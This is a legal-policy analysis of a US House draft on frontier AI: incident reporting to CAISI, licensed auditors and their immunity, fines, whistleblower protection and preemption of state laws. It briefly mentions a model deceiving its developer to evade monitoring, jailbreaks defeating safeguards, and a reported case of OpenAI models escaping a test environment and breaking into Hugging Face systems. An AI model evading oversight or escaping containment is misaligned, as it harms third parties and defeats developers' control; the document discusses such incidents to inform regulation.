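The draft lists three kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft; a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures; and loss of control of a model. Unlike the state laws, it counts a theft or a loss of control even if no one is hurt.

The second kind of incident has no minimum size. Whenever a prompt gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent (a jailbreak), those safeguards have arguably failed. A developer with millions of users could find many such failures in a day. CAISI's director would have to review every report, and the center might struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

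The draft's list of incidents omits two that California's law includes. The first is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum also noticed this omission. Successful deception might count as a failure of safeguards, but an attempt that the developer caught in time probably would not, although regulators would want to hear about it. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If terrorists built a weapon with the help of a model that had no relevant safeguards, no safeguard would have failed, and the attack might not fit any of the draft's three categories. The FRONTIER Act restored both incidents to the list.

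All frontier developers must report an incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. ArentFox Schiff treats these as separate duties, which is the more sensible reading. But the 15-day rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that telling law enforcement replaces the report to CAISI. CAISI's specialists would then hear nothing directly from the company in an emergency.

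A report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the director does not have to review these reports. CAISI has 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system, so the 15-day reporting duty might have no practical effect for the first six months.

The director must also set up a confidential channel through which large developers can report catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The draft does not require developers to use it and sets no schedule for reports. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the channel as an addition to the state laws, but California already has one for the regular summaries its law requires. The June draft omits that requirement, which the FRONTIER Act restored.

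### Three developers above the threshold

Suppose three companies train equally capable models, each using 2 × 10^26 operations, and release them in the same week. In the previous calendar year, the first company and its affiliates had revenue of $30 million, the second $200 million and the third $600 million.

| Duty in the June draft | $30 million | $200 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
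| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | No | Yes |
| Review the framework yearly and justify material changes within 30 days | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no knowingly false statements in that report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No | Yes | Yes |
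| Hire a licensed auditor | No | No | Yes |

The first company has no duties under section 111 because it is not a frontier developer. If thieves copied its model's weights, it would not have to tell CAISI. California's law would require it to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the second company must publish a report and disclose incidents, but it does not need a plan for preventing them. Only the third has to write down how it manages catastrophic risk and let outsiders check.

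The draft contains no specific exemption for open-source developers, so a company that gives its model away has the same duties as any other company with the same revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, however, says the draft would exempt open-source developers from transparency reporting.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a laboratory's resources. Under ideal conditions, chips that each perform a quadrillion operations per second would need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $56 million. The first company's model would cost twice as much, and a company that spends over $110 million on one training run while earning $30 million a year must have a rich backer. The computing threshold already excludes the two-person startup that Trahan wanted to protect, so the revenue floor mostly benefits companies funded by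 investors. A laboratory that raised billions and delayed selling anything could stay exempt for as long as section 111 was in force.

The test also lags behind growth, because it is based on the previous calendar year. If the first company's new model earned $1 billion by December, the company would still have no obligations until January.

CAISI could not close these gaps by itself. Trahan's office said the Commerce Department could update key definitions by rule. The text does let the department decide what counts as a substantial or material modification. But for the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, it only directs CAISI's director to recommend updates to Congress each year, starting by January 1, 2028. The sponsors removed the revenue floor for basic duties when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

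## Licensed auditors, whistleblower protection and penalties

Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft calls its licensed auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a member of Fathom, an organization that campaigns for IVOs, says Fathom developed the idea a decade ago. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a basic model in which AI companies volunteer for verification to earn public trust and more legal certainty. The draft would make verification compulsory for large developers, and Fathom supports requiring it where the stakes are catastrophic.

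The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan argues that private auditors can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also favor private auditors, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. The researchers want public authorities to set the rules and to act against negligent or misleading audits. The draft adopts this division of labor but gives the government few ways to punish a bad auditor.

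### How an auditor gets and loses a license

An applicant would send CAISI a plan for checking developers' compliance, judging their safeguards, prescribing corrections and keeping its own methods up to date. Before granting a license, the director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate to ensure that audited models reach acceptable levels of mitigation for each of the three routes to catastrophe. No auditor could honestly promise that result, because the draft does not clearly oblige developers to follow an auditor's recommendations.

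CAISI would write the independence rules, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and to examine their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. Unlike the Illinois act, the draft itself does not ban fees that depend on the audit's result. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for moves in both directions.

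The director must revoke a license if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously departs from it or loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The director must also revoke the license if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, so a firm that had done careful work could lose its license over one bad model. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but if only two or three firms held licenses, CAISI might hesitate to revoke one.

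### What the auditor examines

Each large developer must retain an IVO of its choice within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The developer must give the auditor timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the auditor must report any material limit on what it could see. CAISI can order extra audits, for instance after a critical safety incident.

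The auditor's report to CAISI must describe:

- the scope of the audit, the period it covers, and the materials and methods used;
- how far the developer complied with the law and its own framework, including any failures;
- whether its safeguards are adequate for each route to catastrophe;
- any corrections it needs to make;
- its internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for compliance.

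The lead auditor must sign the report and certify that it is accurate, omits nothing material and involves no conflict of interest.

Illinois requires auditors to check a developer's compliance, but not to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model answers more than half correctly. An auditor checking compliance would look for records that the developer ran the test, scored it honestly and acted on the result. Judging adequacy would also involve deciding whether 200 questions can reveal a dangerous ability, whether one half is a sensible threshold, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

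The draft gives auditors access to systems and lets each applicant propose its methods, but it does not explicitly require an IVO to run its own tests on a model. Whether an IVO had to do so would depend on the plans CAISI approved and the minimum requirements it set. Fathom, which compares the assessment of adequacy to a crash test, nevertheless reads the draft as requiring auditors to examine models with their own tools.

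*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, compares the draft's audits to those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in which a company's managers design its financial controls and an outside auditor attests to them. The analysis warns that judging adequacy tends to become box-ticking unless the standard sets a minimum, and the draft's standard is the loose comparison of benefits with risks in section 101.

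The analysis also notes that after an audit, the developer must send CAISI the auditor's telephone number but does not have to identify the exact version of the model that was assessed. A company could therefore have one version assessed and release another. The analysis suggests registering a digital fingerprint of the assessed weights and having the auditor confirm that the released weights match.

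### From an adverse finding to a response

Suppose an IVO has approved a developer's safeguards and then learns that users have found a reliable way around them. Once the IVO determines that its earlier finding is no longer valid, a series of deadlines begins. The table shows the latest possible dates.

| Day | Who acts | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO | Determines that its earlier finding no longer holds |
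| 7 | IVO | Sends CAISI a supplemental report with the new information, any further corrections needed and a judgment on whether catastrophe is imminent |
| 14 | Developer | Sends CAISI its response, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 28 | Developer | Gives the IVO a written account of the corrective action it has taken, "if any" |

A developer could meet the last deadline by stating that it had done nothing, and its account goes to the auditor rather than to CAISI. The section's list of finable violations omits these deadlines, so a developer that ignored them would not clearly risk a fine, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. After a routine audit, by contrast, the developer must send CAISI a report on the findings and its response within 30 days, and it can be fined for missing that deadline.

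If a developer's failure to comply with section 112, which mostly concerns audits, creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO has seven days to refer the matter to the U.S. Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general. DLA Piper describes these referrals as mandatory in any case of imminent catastrophic risk, which is broader than the draft's text. If a developer cooperated fully with its IVO and still had a dangerous model, the IVO would have to tell CAISI but might have no duty to tell the Attorney General.

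### Who sees the reports

CAISI and participating state attorneys general would receive the audit reports, but the public would not. The draft exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records, and does not require anyone to publish a summary of an individual audit. Illinois requires both a summary and a redacted copy. CAISI would publish periodic reports on the combined findings, which might show that a developer had inadequate safeguards without naming it.

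A full report could show attackers where a model's defenses are weak, so there is good reason to keep some of this secret. Redaction would solve most of that problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted versions and giving full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

A confidentiality clause in section 102 could also obstruct enforcement. It bars any government from using information "to regulate an activity" of a company if the company provided that information under CAISI's list of duties. Those duties include running the audit program and referring matters from audits to the Attorney General. The clause would make sense for a center that relies on voluntary cooperation, but it fits badly with compulsory audits. A court would probably try to reconcile the two provisions, and the sponsors could avoid the dispute by limiting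 the clause to information that companies volunteer.

### Whether enough auditors exist

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They found that auditing of this kind did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, tested models once, and rarely examined how the company managed risk.

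The same paper describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and its earliest examples, according to the paper, include a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of an Anthropic risk report. At the second level, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. The draft's access rights suggest at least the second level, so licensed auditors would have to produce more thorough assessments, twice a year, than the best evaluators had produced so far.

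The timetable makes a shortage of licensed auditors likely. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI under the new law and three more months to appoint a director. That could leave about seven months to write regulations, review applications and issue licenses before developers had to hire auditors. The draft includes no extension if nobody has a license by then. Section 112 also expires after three years, so a new firm would be hiring scarce experts for about two years of guaranteed business.

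Very few companies train frontier models, so an IVO could hardly avoid earning most of its revenue from a few large clients, which would have considerable influence over it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as warnings about this kind of dependence. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble. He thinks the draft could prevent this because CAISI could set standards and withdraw licenses. That seems right if CAISI is willing to use those powers, but developers would still choose their auditors.

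### The auditors' immunity

The draft would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they audited, except for federal claims for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The plaintiff would have to prove the claim by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The plaintiff also could not demand documents from the auditor until the auditor had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

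The definition of willful misconduct comes from 42 U.S.C. § 247d–6d, the vaccine-liability law that is also the source of the draft's stray reference to a "covered countermeasure." The auditor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit, so recklessness is not enough. Under the draft, an auditor who complied with section 112 and CAISI's rules and guidance cannot have committed willful misconduct.

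Suppose an auditor approves a developer's safeguards without testing anything, and criminals then use the model in an attack that causes $2 billion in damage but injures nobody. The victims could not sue the auditor for those losses, even if it had lied. CAISI could revoke the auditor's license, and lying to a federal agency is generally a crime, but the fines in section 112 apply only to developers.

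The case for immunity is that few firms would accept the work without it. A catastrophe could cost far more than an audit firm could earn in fees, and insurers have been seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies. An auditor who feared ruin might also write vague reports or avoid the riskiest developers. The draft leaves state common-law claims in place, so victims could still sue the developer, which controls the model and has more money.

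The threat of lawsuits is one of the main reasons for auditors to be careful. Brundage and colleagues list liability, along with regulation and market pressure, among the ways to hold auditors to high standards. They support protecting auditors who work in good faith, but only if the auditors follow best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The draft's only condition is that the auditor held a license at the time of the audit. The draft also copies the legal immunity for medicines without two of its features. That immunity begins only after the health secretary declares an emergency, and a federal program can compensate people seriously injured by the medicines.

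The draft's immunity is broader than it needs to be. Congress could protect auditors from claims over honest mistakes, or cap their liability, and still let victims sue over recklessness and fraud.

### Fines and the role of the states

A developer that violates section 111, or most of its duties under section 112, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a large developer refused for 30 days to give its auditor the training records it had requested, the maximum would be:

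30 days × $1 million = $30 million

If it also went those 30 days without filing its post-audit report, the maximum penalty would double to $60 million. The U.S. Attorney General would have to sue to collect the money and could also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply.

A $30 million penalty for 30 days of defiance is 6 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.1 percent for one that takes in $30 billion. The Canary Institute calculates that even a full year of defiance on one count would cost the larger company $365 million, or little more than 1 percent of its revenue. The institute suggests a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1 percent of annual revenue, whichever is greater. Under that rule, 30 days could cost the larger company $900 million.

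Commentators disagree about how these fines compare with those in state law. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the draft vastly increases companies' exposure, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks its penalties may be less stringent, partly because New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The state maximum is higher for a second false statement, but the draft's daily fines are clearer and probably much larger for a refusal that lasts for weeks.

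State attorneys general can opt in to receive incident and audit reports and to sue for the same fines and injunctions. A state official who sues must notify the federal Attorney General, who can join the case. If the federal government brings its own case over the same violations, the state's case stops.

Trahan's office says this arrangement means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." That is true if the Attorney General does nothing, but an Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could sue it and settle for a small sum. The state's case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding resolution. States also could not opt in until the Commerce Department and CAISI had written the necessary rules. Trahan's office says states would receive all non-public information from the audits, but the text omits developers' routine post-audit reports from what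 states would receive.

### Whether the government could stop a release

Neither CAISI nor an auditor could veto a release. The nearest substitute is an injunction, which can enforce only the duties that the draft creates. If a large developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with a certain dangerous ability and was about to release one, a court could order it to stop. A court might also delay a release until the developer published the required transparency report.

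If the company had promised little, an auditor's conclusion that its safeguards were inadequate would probably not be enough, because the draft does not directly require developers to achieve acceptable mitigation. Bullock similarly criticizes the draft because a developer that hires an auditor and grants access may not have to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. CAISI could try to fill the gap by regulation, since it must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but Bullock doubts that courts would accept such a broad reading of its powers. He would prefer an explicit duty in the statute, and says Trahan's office has indicated that it may be willing to fix this.

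In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Canary Institute's analysis uses the case to show that the draft offers "visibility" but not "control". Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to send CAISI a confidential report within 15 days, but it could have kept using the models. The analysis omits CAISI's power to order an extra audit, though that audit could not by itself have taken a model out of use.

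The government can already restrict some models under other laws. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use entirely.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Section 113 would forbid employers to punish workers for reporting violations of federal law related to AI. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at companies of any size, and it has no expiry date. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor, but the section does not mention the press. Workers would be protected if they reasonably believed the company broke the law, even if they turned out to be wrong.

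A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from a law that protects airline workers. That law's 90-day deadline for complaints would probably apply here too. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker can go to federal court and ask for a jury.

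A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

The section's main weakness is its narrow definition of a violation. The section is based on the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Obernolte sponsored in the House. That bill also protects people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The June draft's definition omits both.

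Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If the developer's framework requires action on that result and the developer takes none, it has violated section 111 and the engineer can safely report it. If the framework's threshold is too high to catch the problem, the developer may have broken no law, and the engineer may have no protection. The Institute for Law & AI considers protection in this second kind of case the most important feature of the Senate bill. Bullock calls its absence from the discussion draft a serious defect, and points out that state laws, including California's, already protect workers who report violations of law.

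The draft may protect more disclosures than its critics think, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employment, one of which includes reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But Congress wrote that law for government employees, and a court might decide that it adds nothing for staff at private companies, so an engineer deciding whether to risk a career could not rely on it. Trahan's office describes the section as protecting reports of legal violations, and Bullock says the office may be willing to fix this problem as well.

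Restoring the Senate bill's wording might not be enough. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from two organizations that work on AI whistleblowing and risk, recommends dropping the phrase about a company's failure to respond appropriately, because the bill does not define it. A worker would then need to point only to the danger. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Illinois also require frontier developers to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, while the draft requires neither.

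## The three-year ban on state AI development laws

Section 121, which limits state power, takes up less than three of the June draft's 269 pages. Its reach depends on one sentence, a few definitions and three exceptions, and commentators who have studied them closely disagree about how many state laws it would block.

### What section 121 forbids

The U.S. House of Representatives draft would bar states, cities and counties from adopting, keeping or enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The ban would cover existing laws as well as new ones.

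The draft defines development as anything a developer does with respect to a model before deploying it. Its three examples are setting the objectives of training or fine-tuning, changing the model's weights, and deciding whether the model meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. The list is not exhaustive, so choosing training data would almost certainly count too.

A developer is anyone who sets those objectives and performs or directs the work on the weights. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tunes a free model on its own records would be a developer, and no state could specifically regulate how it fine-tuned the model.

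Section 121 defines deploying a model as making it available for use, copying or combination with other software. Unlike the definition used for the federal duties, this one is not limited to access by outsiders, so a company that gives its own staff a new model for everyday work has arguably deployed it. If so, states could still regulate how AI companies use their unreleased models internally, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

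Section 121 then lists what the ban leaves alone:

- **General laws and common-law remedies.** A state's ordinary laws on fraud or job discrimination would apply to AI developers as they do to everyone else. People could also still sue under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, which include negligence.
- **Activity at or after deployment.** States could regulate how anyone offers, distributes or uses an AI system, product or service built on a model.
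- **Powers the draft itself gives states.** State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, and states could pass laws to support that work, for example on how officials handle confidential audit reports.

Under the first exception, a jury could find that a company trained a model carelessly and award damages, but the state legislature could not specify in advance what careful training requires. The ban might also cover a new statute making AI developers automatically liable for certain harms, because it would be neither a general law nor part of the common law.

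Courts, not a federal agency, would decide which state laws remain in force, and companies or the Justice Department would have to bring the challenges. A judge could suspend a state law fairly quickly, but a final ruling on appeal might not come until much of the three years had passed.

### How named state laws would fare

The table sorts the main laws by how section 121 would most likely affect them. Several appear more than once because the section would affect only some of their provisions.

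| State provision | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and related audits in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Falls, at least for work before release |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Falls |
| California privacy rules on training automated decision tools | Probably falls |
| Incident reports about released models under the three frontier laws | A court would have to decide |
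| California's SB 942, on watermarks | A court would have to decide |
| Colorado's rule that developers describe their training data to customers | A court would have to decide |
| Texas's ban on developing certain harmful systems | A court would have to decide |
| Colorado's consumer notices and human review | Survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law and typical rules for companion chatbots | Survives |
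| General laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection | Survives |

The three frontier laws are the clearest targets. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 as focused primarily on the development of frontier models. SB 53's framework covers how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which almost exactly matches the third example in section 121's definition of development. The three laws remain clear targets despite the label "federalized" in the FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

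Some parts of the frontier laws might survive the ban. Reports of dangerous failures in models already on the market concern activity after deployment. New York's registration rule applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the ban clearly covers only development. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the California law also calls for a public computing cluster, which does not regulate anyone. A court would have to decide whether each remaining part could work on its own. The sponsors seem to have expected the federal safety regime to replace all three state ones, but section 121 does not clearly achieve that.

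AB 2013 is a fairly close case. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post a summary of their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* shows that "train" also includes testing, validating and fine-tuning. California could argue that the law regulates the offering of a product and leaves developers free to train as they like. But developers must post the summary before release, and it is entirely about development. Trahan's office, Bullock and more sympathetic readers of AB 2013 on the other side of the preemption debate all expect at least part of it to be preempted.

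Accounts differ on the other California law that Trahan's office named. The FAQ names SB 942, as Roll Call also reported, but at least one online summary names AB 1008. The office's section-by-section summary names no state law under section 121.

SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The FAQ says the draft would preempt part of this law but doesn't specify which part. It explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop voluntary standards instead. That is a policy reason for dropping the state rule, but voluntary standards do not override state law by themselves. Preemption would depend on whether watermarking counts as development. A company can train a model to leave a hidden mark in its output or add the mark afterwards with separate software. If the second method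 satisfies SB 942, California has a good argument that the law regulates a deployed product.

Colorado has replaced the Colorado AI Act, which made the state a target of preemption campaigns, with a much narrower law. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services.

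Most of the duties in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) fall on businesses that use automated decision tools. A lender that relies on one must tell applicants that it does and explain a refusal within 30 days. An applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. These duties apply after deployment, so the ban would not affect them.

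The tool's developer must also give the lender documents that include the categories of training data, to the extent known. This resembles AB 2013, but Colorado has a better case for keeping its rule, because the documents are part of supplying a product to a business customer and help that customer use it properly. Even if a court struck out the training-data item, the rest of the statute could still operate.

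The ban is even less likely to block chatbot laws. DLA Piper expected the draft to leave rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots alone, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to training. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates how companies offer chatbots, requiring operators to make disclosures, respond to signs of suicidal thinking and protect minors. Under the act, a model's developer is not liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

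### The case for a broad reading

Bullock thinks the ban is sweeping. He concedes that "specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to", a phrase in other preemption laws that can preempt any state law connected to the subject. But he considers it broader than the wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate such messages. Under that wording, a court looks at what the text of the state law covers. No existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning.

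Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law makes companies do, regardless of its label. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Court struck down the ban, holding that although it applied to sales, it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." If the ban had been allowed, any state could have controlled slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

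Applied to AI, this reasoning would prevent a state from banning the sale of untested models as a way to require safety tests. Bullock would extend the same reasoning to any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. He concludes that section 121 would almost certainly override California's AB 2013, parts of its privacy regulations, the new Colorado law and a Texas law known as TRAIGA. He is unsure about child-safety rules for chatbots.

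The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), arguing that companies can fix a biased or dangerous model only by changing its training. It therefore treats state laws on addictive design, self-harm, wage-setting algorithms and imitation of artists as development laws, even when they are written to regulate products.

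That argument is too broad. A company running a chatbot can screen messages with a second model, block certain replies, change the chatbot's standing instructions or refer a user in distress to a person. These safeguards are imperfect, but most laws do not require perfection. The group's argument is stronger when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can run the model without the company's filters. Training may then be the only stage at which the company can add a lasting safeguard.

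The group is also right that the evidence of discrimination is often in training records that only the developer holds. Section 121 would still let a person suing under a general civil rights law ask a court to order the developer to produce those records. But it could prevent a state from requiring AI developers to create and keep them, so a developer might have none to produce.

### The case for a narrow reading

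*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that he keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". State laws usually call any company that builds an AI product a developer, while Section 121 applies the word only to those who work on a model's weights. A company that builds a hiring tool around another firm's model is a developer in Colorado, but under the draft it is using a model that someone else has deployed. States could therefore keep regulating much of what they call development.

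This is a good answer to part of Bullock's argument, and it makes his claim about the whole Colorado law hard to defend. But Out of Control overstates how few companies develop models. The newsletter concentrates on frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and come from a handful of companies. The draft's definition covers any set of weights calculated by machine learning. Suppose a landlord's software scores applicants like this:

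score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × years in last home) − (w₃ × missed payments)

If the software worked out the three weights from past tenants' records, those weights are an AI model, and the firm that ran the calculation is its developer. The word "model" limits the kind of work the ban covers but does little to limit how many companies it covers.

Two other parts of the text support the narrow reading. According to the opening findings, section 121 is meant to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a law's aim matters more than its side effects. The exception for deployed products would also mean little if the ban preempted every law that could be obeyed by retraining a model, since retraining can change almost anything a model does. Bullock avoids this problem by asking whether retraining is the only realistic way to comply. The answer depends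 on engineering and could change as filters improve.

States could not count on judges to resolve doubts in their favor. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that when Congress writes an explicit preemption clause, courts should follow its plain wording without presuming that state law still applies.

Texas's TRAIGA would be a close case. It forbids building AI systems meant to generate illegal deepfakes or sexual abuse material involving children. Bullock considers this a rule about development. Out of Control replies that the rule concerns systems, and that the state cannot seek civil penalties for a system nobody has deployed. But the timing of a penalty does not change the conduct it punishes. If someone fine-tunes a model to generate such material, the Texas rule applies to their training objective, which is the first example in the draft's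 definition of development. Texas could avoid most of the problem by forbidding distribution instead, and its general criminal laws on such material would apply in any case.

A harder case would be a future state law against distributing any frontier model that its developer had not tested for its ability to help people make biological weapons. The draft expressly preserves laws on distribution, which supports the state. But such a law would in effect order developers to test before release, just as the meat sales ban in effect gave orders to slaughterhouses. Bullock's reading seems more likely to win. If it did not, California could pass most of SB 53 again as a condition of distribution, and the draft's ban on state laws would achieve very little.

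The sponsors could resolve much of this by naming the laws they want to replace, or by limiting the ban to rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Bullock would accept such a trade, and he suggests that if the sponsors already believe the ban is that narrow, they should amend the text to make that clear.

### Any model on one side, frontier models on the other

The ban protects developers of all AI models, but the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations and the revenue thresholds. Below the computing threshold, the draft removes state authority over development without adding federal safety duties.

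Suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue trains its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the draft's threshold. The draft would not require a framework, audit, release report or incident report from the company, and states could not require them for its development work either.

The same would be true of a specialized model that designs proteins or viruses. It might be dangerous with far less computing power, and because it is not a general-purpose model, it would fall outside the federal duties even if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A state that wanted the model's developer to remove data on dangerous pathogens before training would have to wait three years. The state could still regulate who used the finished model and for what.

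More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to this mismatch in a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They wrote that the draft would override laws "related to the development of any AI model" with no federal framework to replace them. They overstate the ban's scope, because the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" covers less than "related to". They also ignore the new duties on frontier developers, but their description is largely correct for all other models.

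AB 2013 shows that the mismatch can affect frontier models too. None of the ten items in a federal release report concerns training data. If AB 2013 were preempted, even the largest companies would be freed from a disclosure duty that has no federal equivalent.

The sponsors object in the FAQ that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and open-source projects have to comply along with the largest laboratories. Such a rule is easy for a state to write, but a small company that releases one model nationwide might have to comply with fifty versions of it. Congress could address that by exempting small developers from state rules, whereas the draft's ban also protects very large companies whenever their models fall below 10^26 operations.

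Few existing state laws regulate the development of smaller models, so the immediate loss would be modest. Bullock worries more about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees the three frontier statutes as foundations for later rules, and expects stricter rules to become politically possible as models grow more capable. His objection carries considerable weight if AI changes quickly, because three years could cover several generations of models.

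### The 36-month timeline

The ban would start on the day the draft became law, but several federal duties would start later. The table gives the latest dates the text allows, rounded to the nearest month.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ban on state development laws begins. So do the federal duties to publish a report with each new frontier model, avoid knowingly false statements in it, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that puts lives at imminent risk. Whistleblower protection also begins. |
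| 2 | The Commerce Department establishes CAISI under its new legal mandate. |
| 5 | The department appoints CAISI's director. |
| 6 | CAISI opens its channels for incident reports and for reports on the risks of internal use. The 15-day reporting duty can now work. |
| 12 | Large developers publish their frameworks and hire their first licensed auditors. |
| 18 | The second round of audits is due to begin. |
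| 24 | The third round is due to begin. Large developers have also reviewed their frameworks for the first time. |
| 30 | The fourth round is due to begin. |
| 36 | The ban expires, along with the duties on transparency and audits and CAISI's legal mandate. Whistleblower protection continues. |

The reporting channels are due only about a month after the deadline for appointing the director who must set them up. A late appointment would probably delay the channels, but the ban would continue.

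### Whether the first year would leave a gap

Critics can point to a year in which states have lost their powers but the main federal duties have not begun. Whether this is a gap depends on the duty. Suppose the draft became law on December 31, 2026.

California has required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026. The ban would have immediately made that duty unenforceable for work before release, and the federal version might not have applied until December 31, 2027. Companies would probably have left their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year no one could have penalized them under SB 53 or section 111 for skipping a test they had promised to run before release.

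Other laws would have covered part of the gap. If a company falsely told the public that it was following its framework, a state could have sued under its general law against deceptive business practices. A company could have avoided that risk by withdrawing the framework or making vaguer promises.

There would have been no comparable gap in audits. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit, and that Illinois's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028. The federal deadline for hiring an auditor would have been one day earlier. If Congress had passed the draft in mid-2027 instead, Illinois's duty would have started about six months before the federal deadline.

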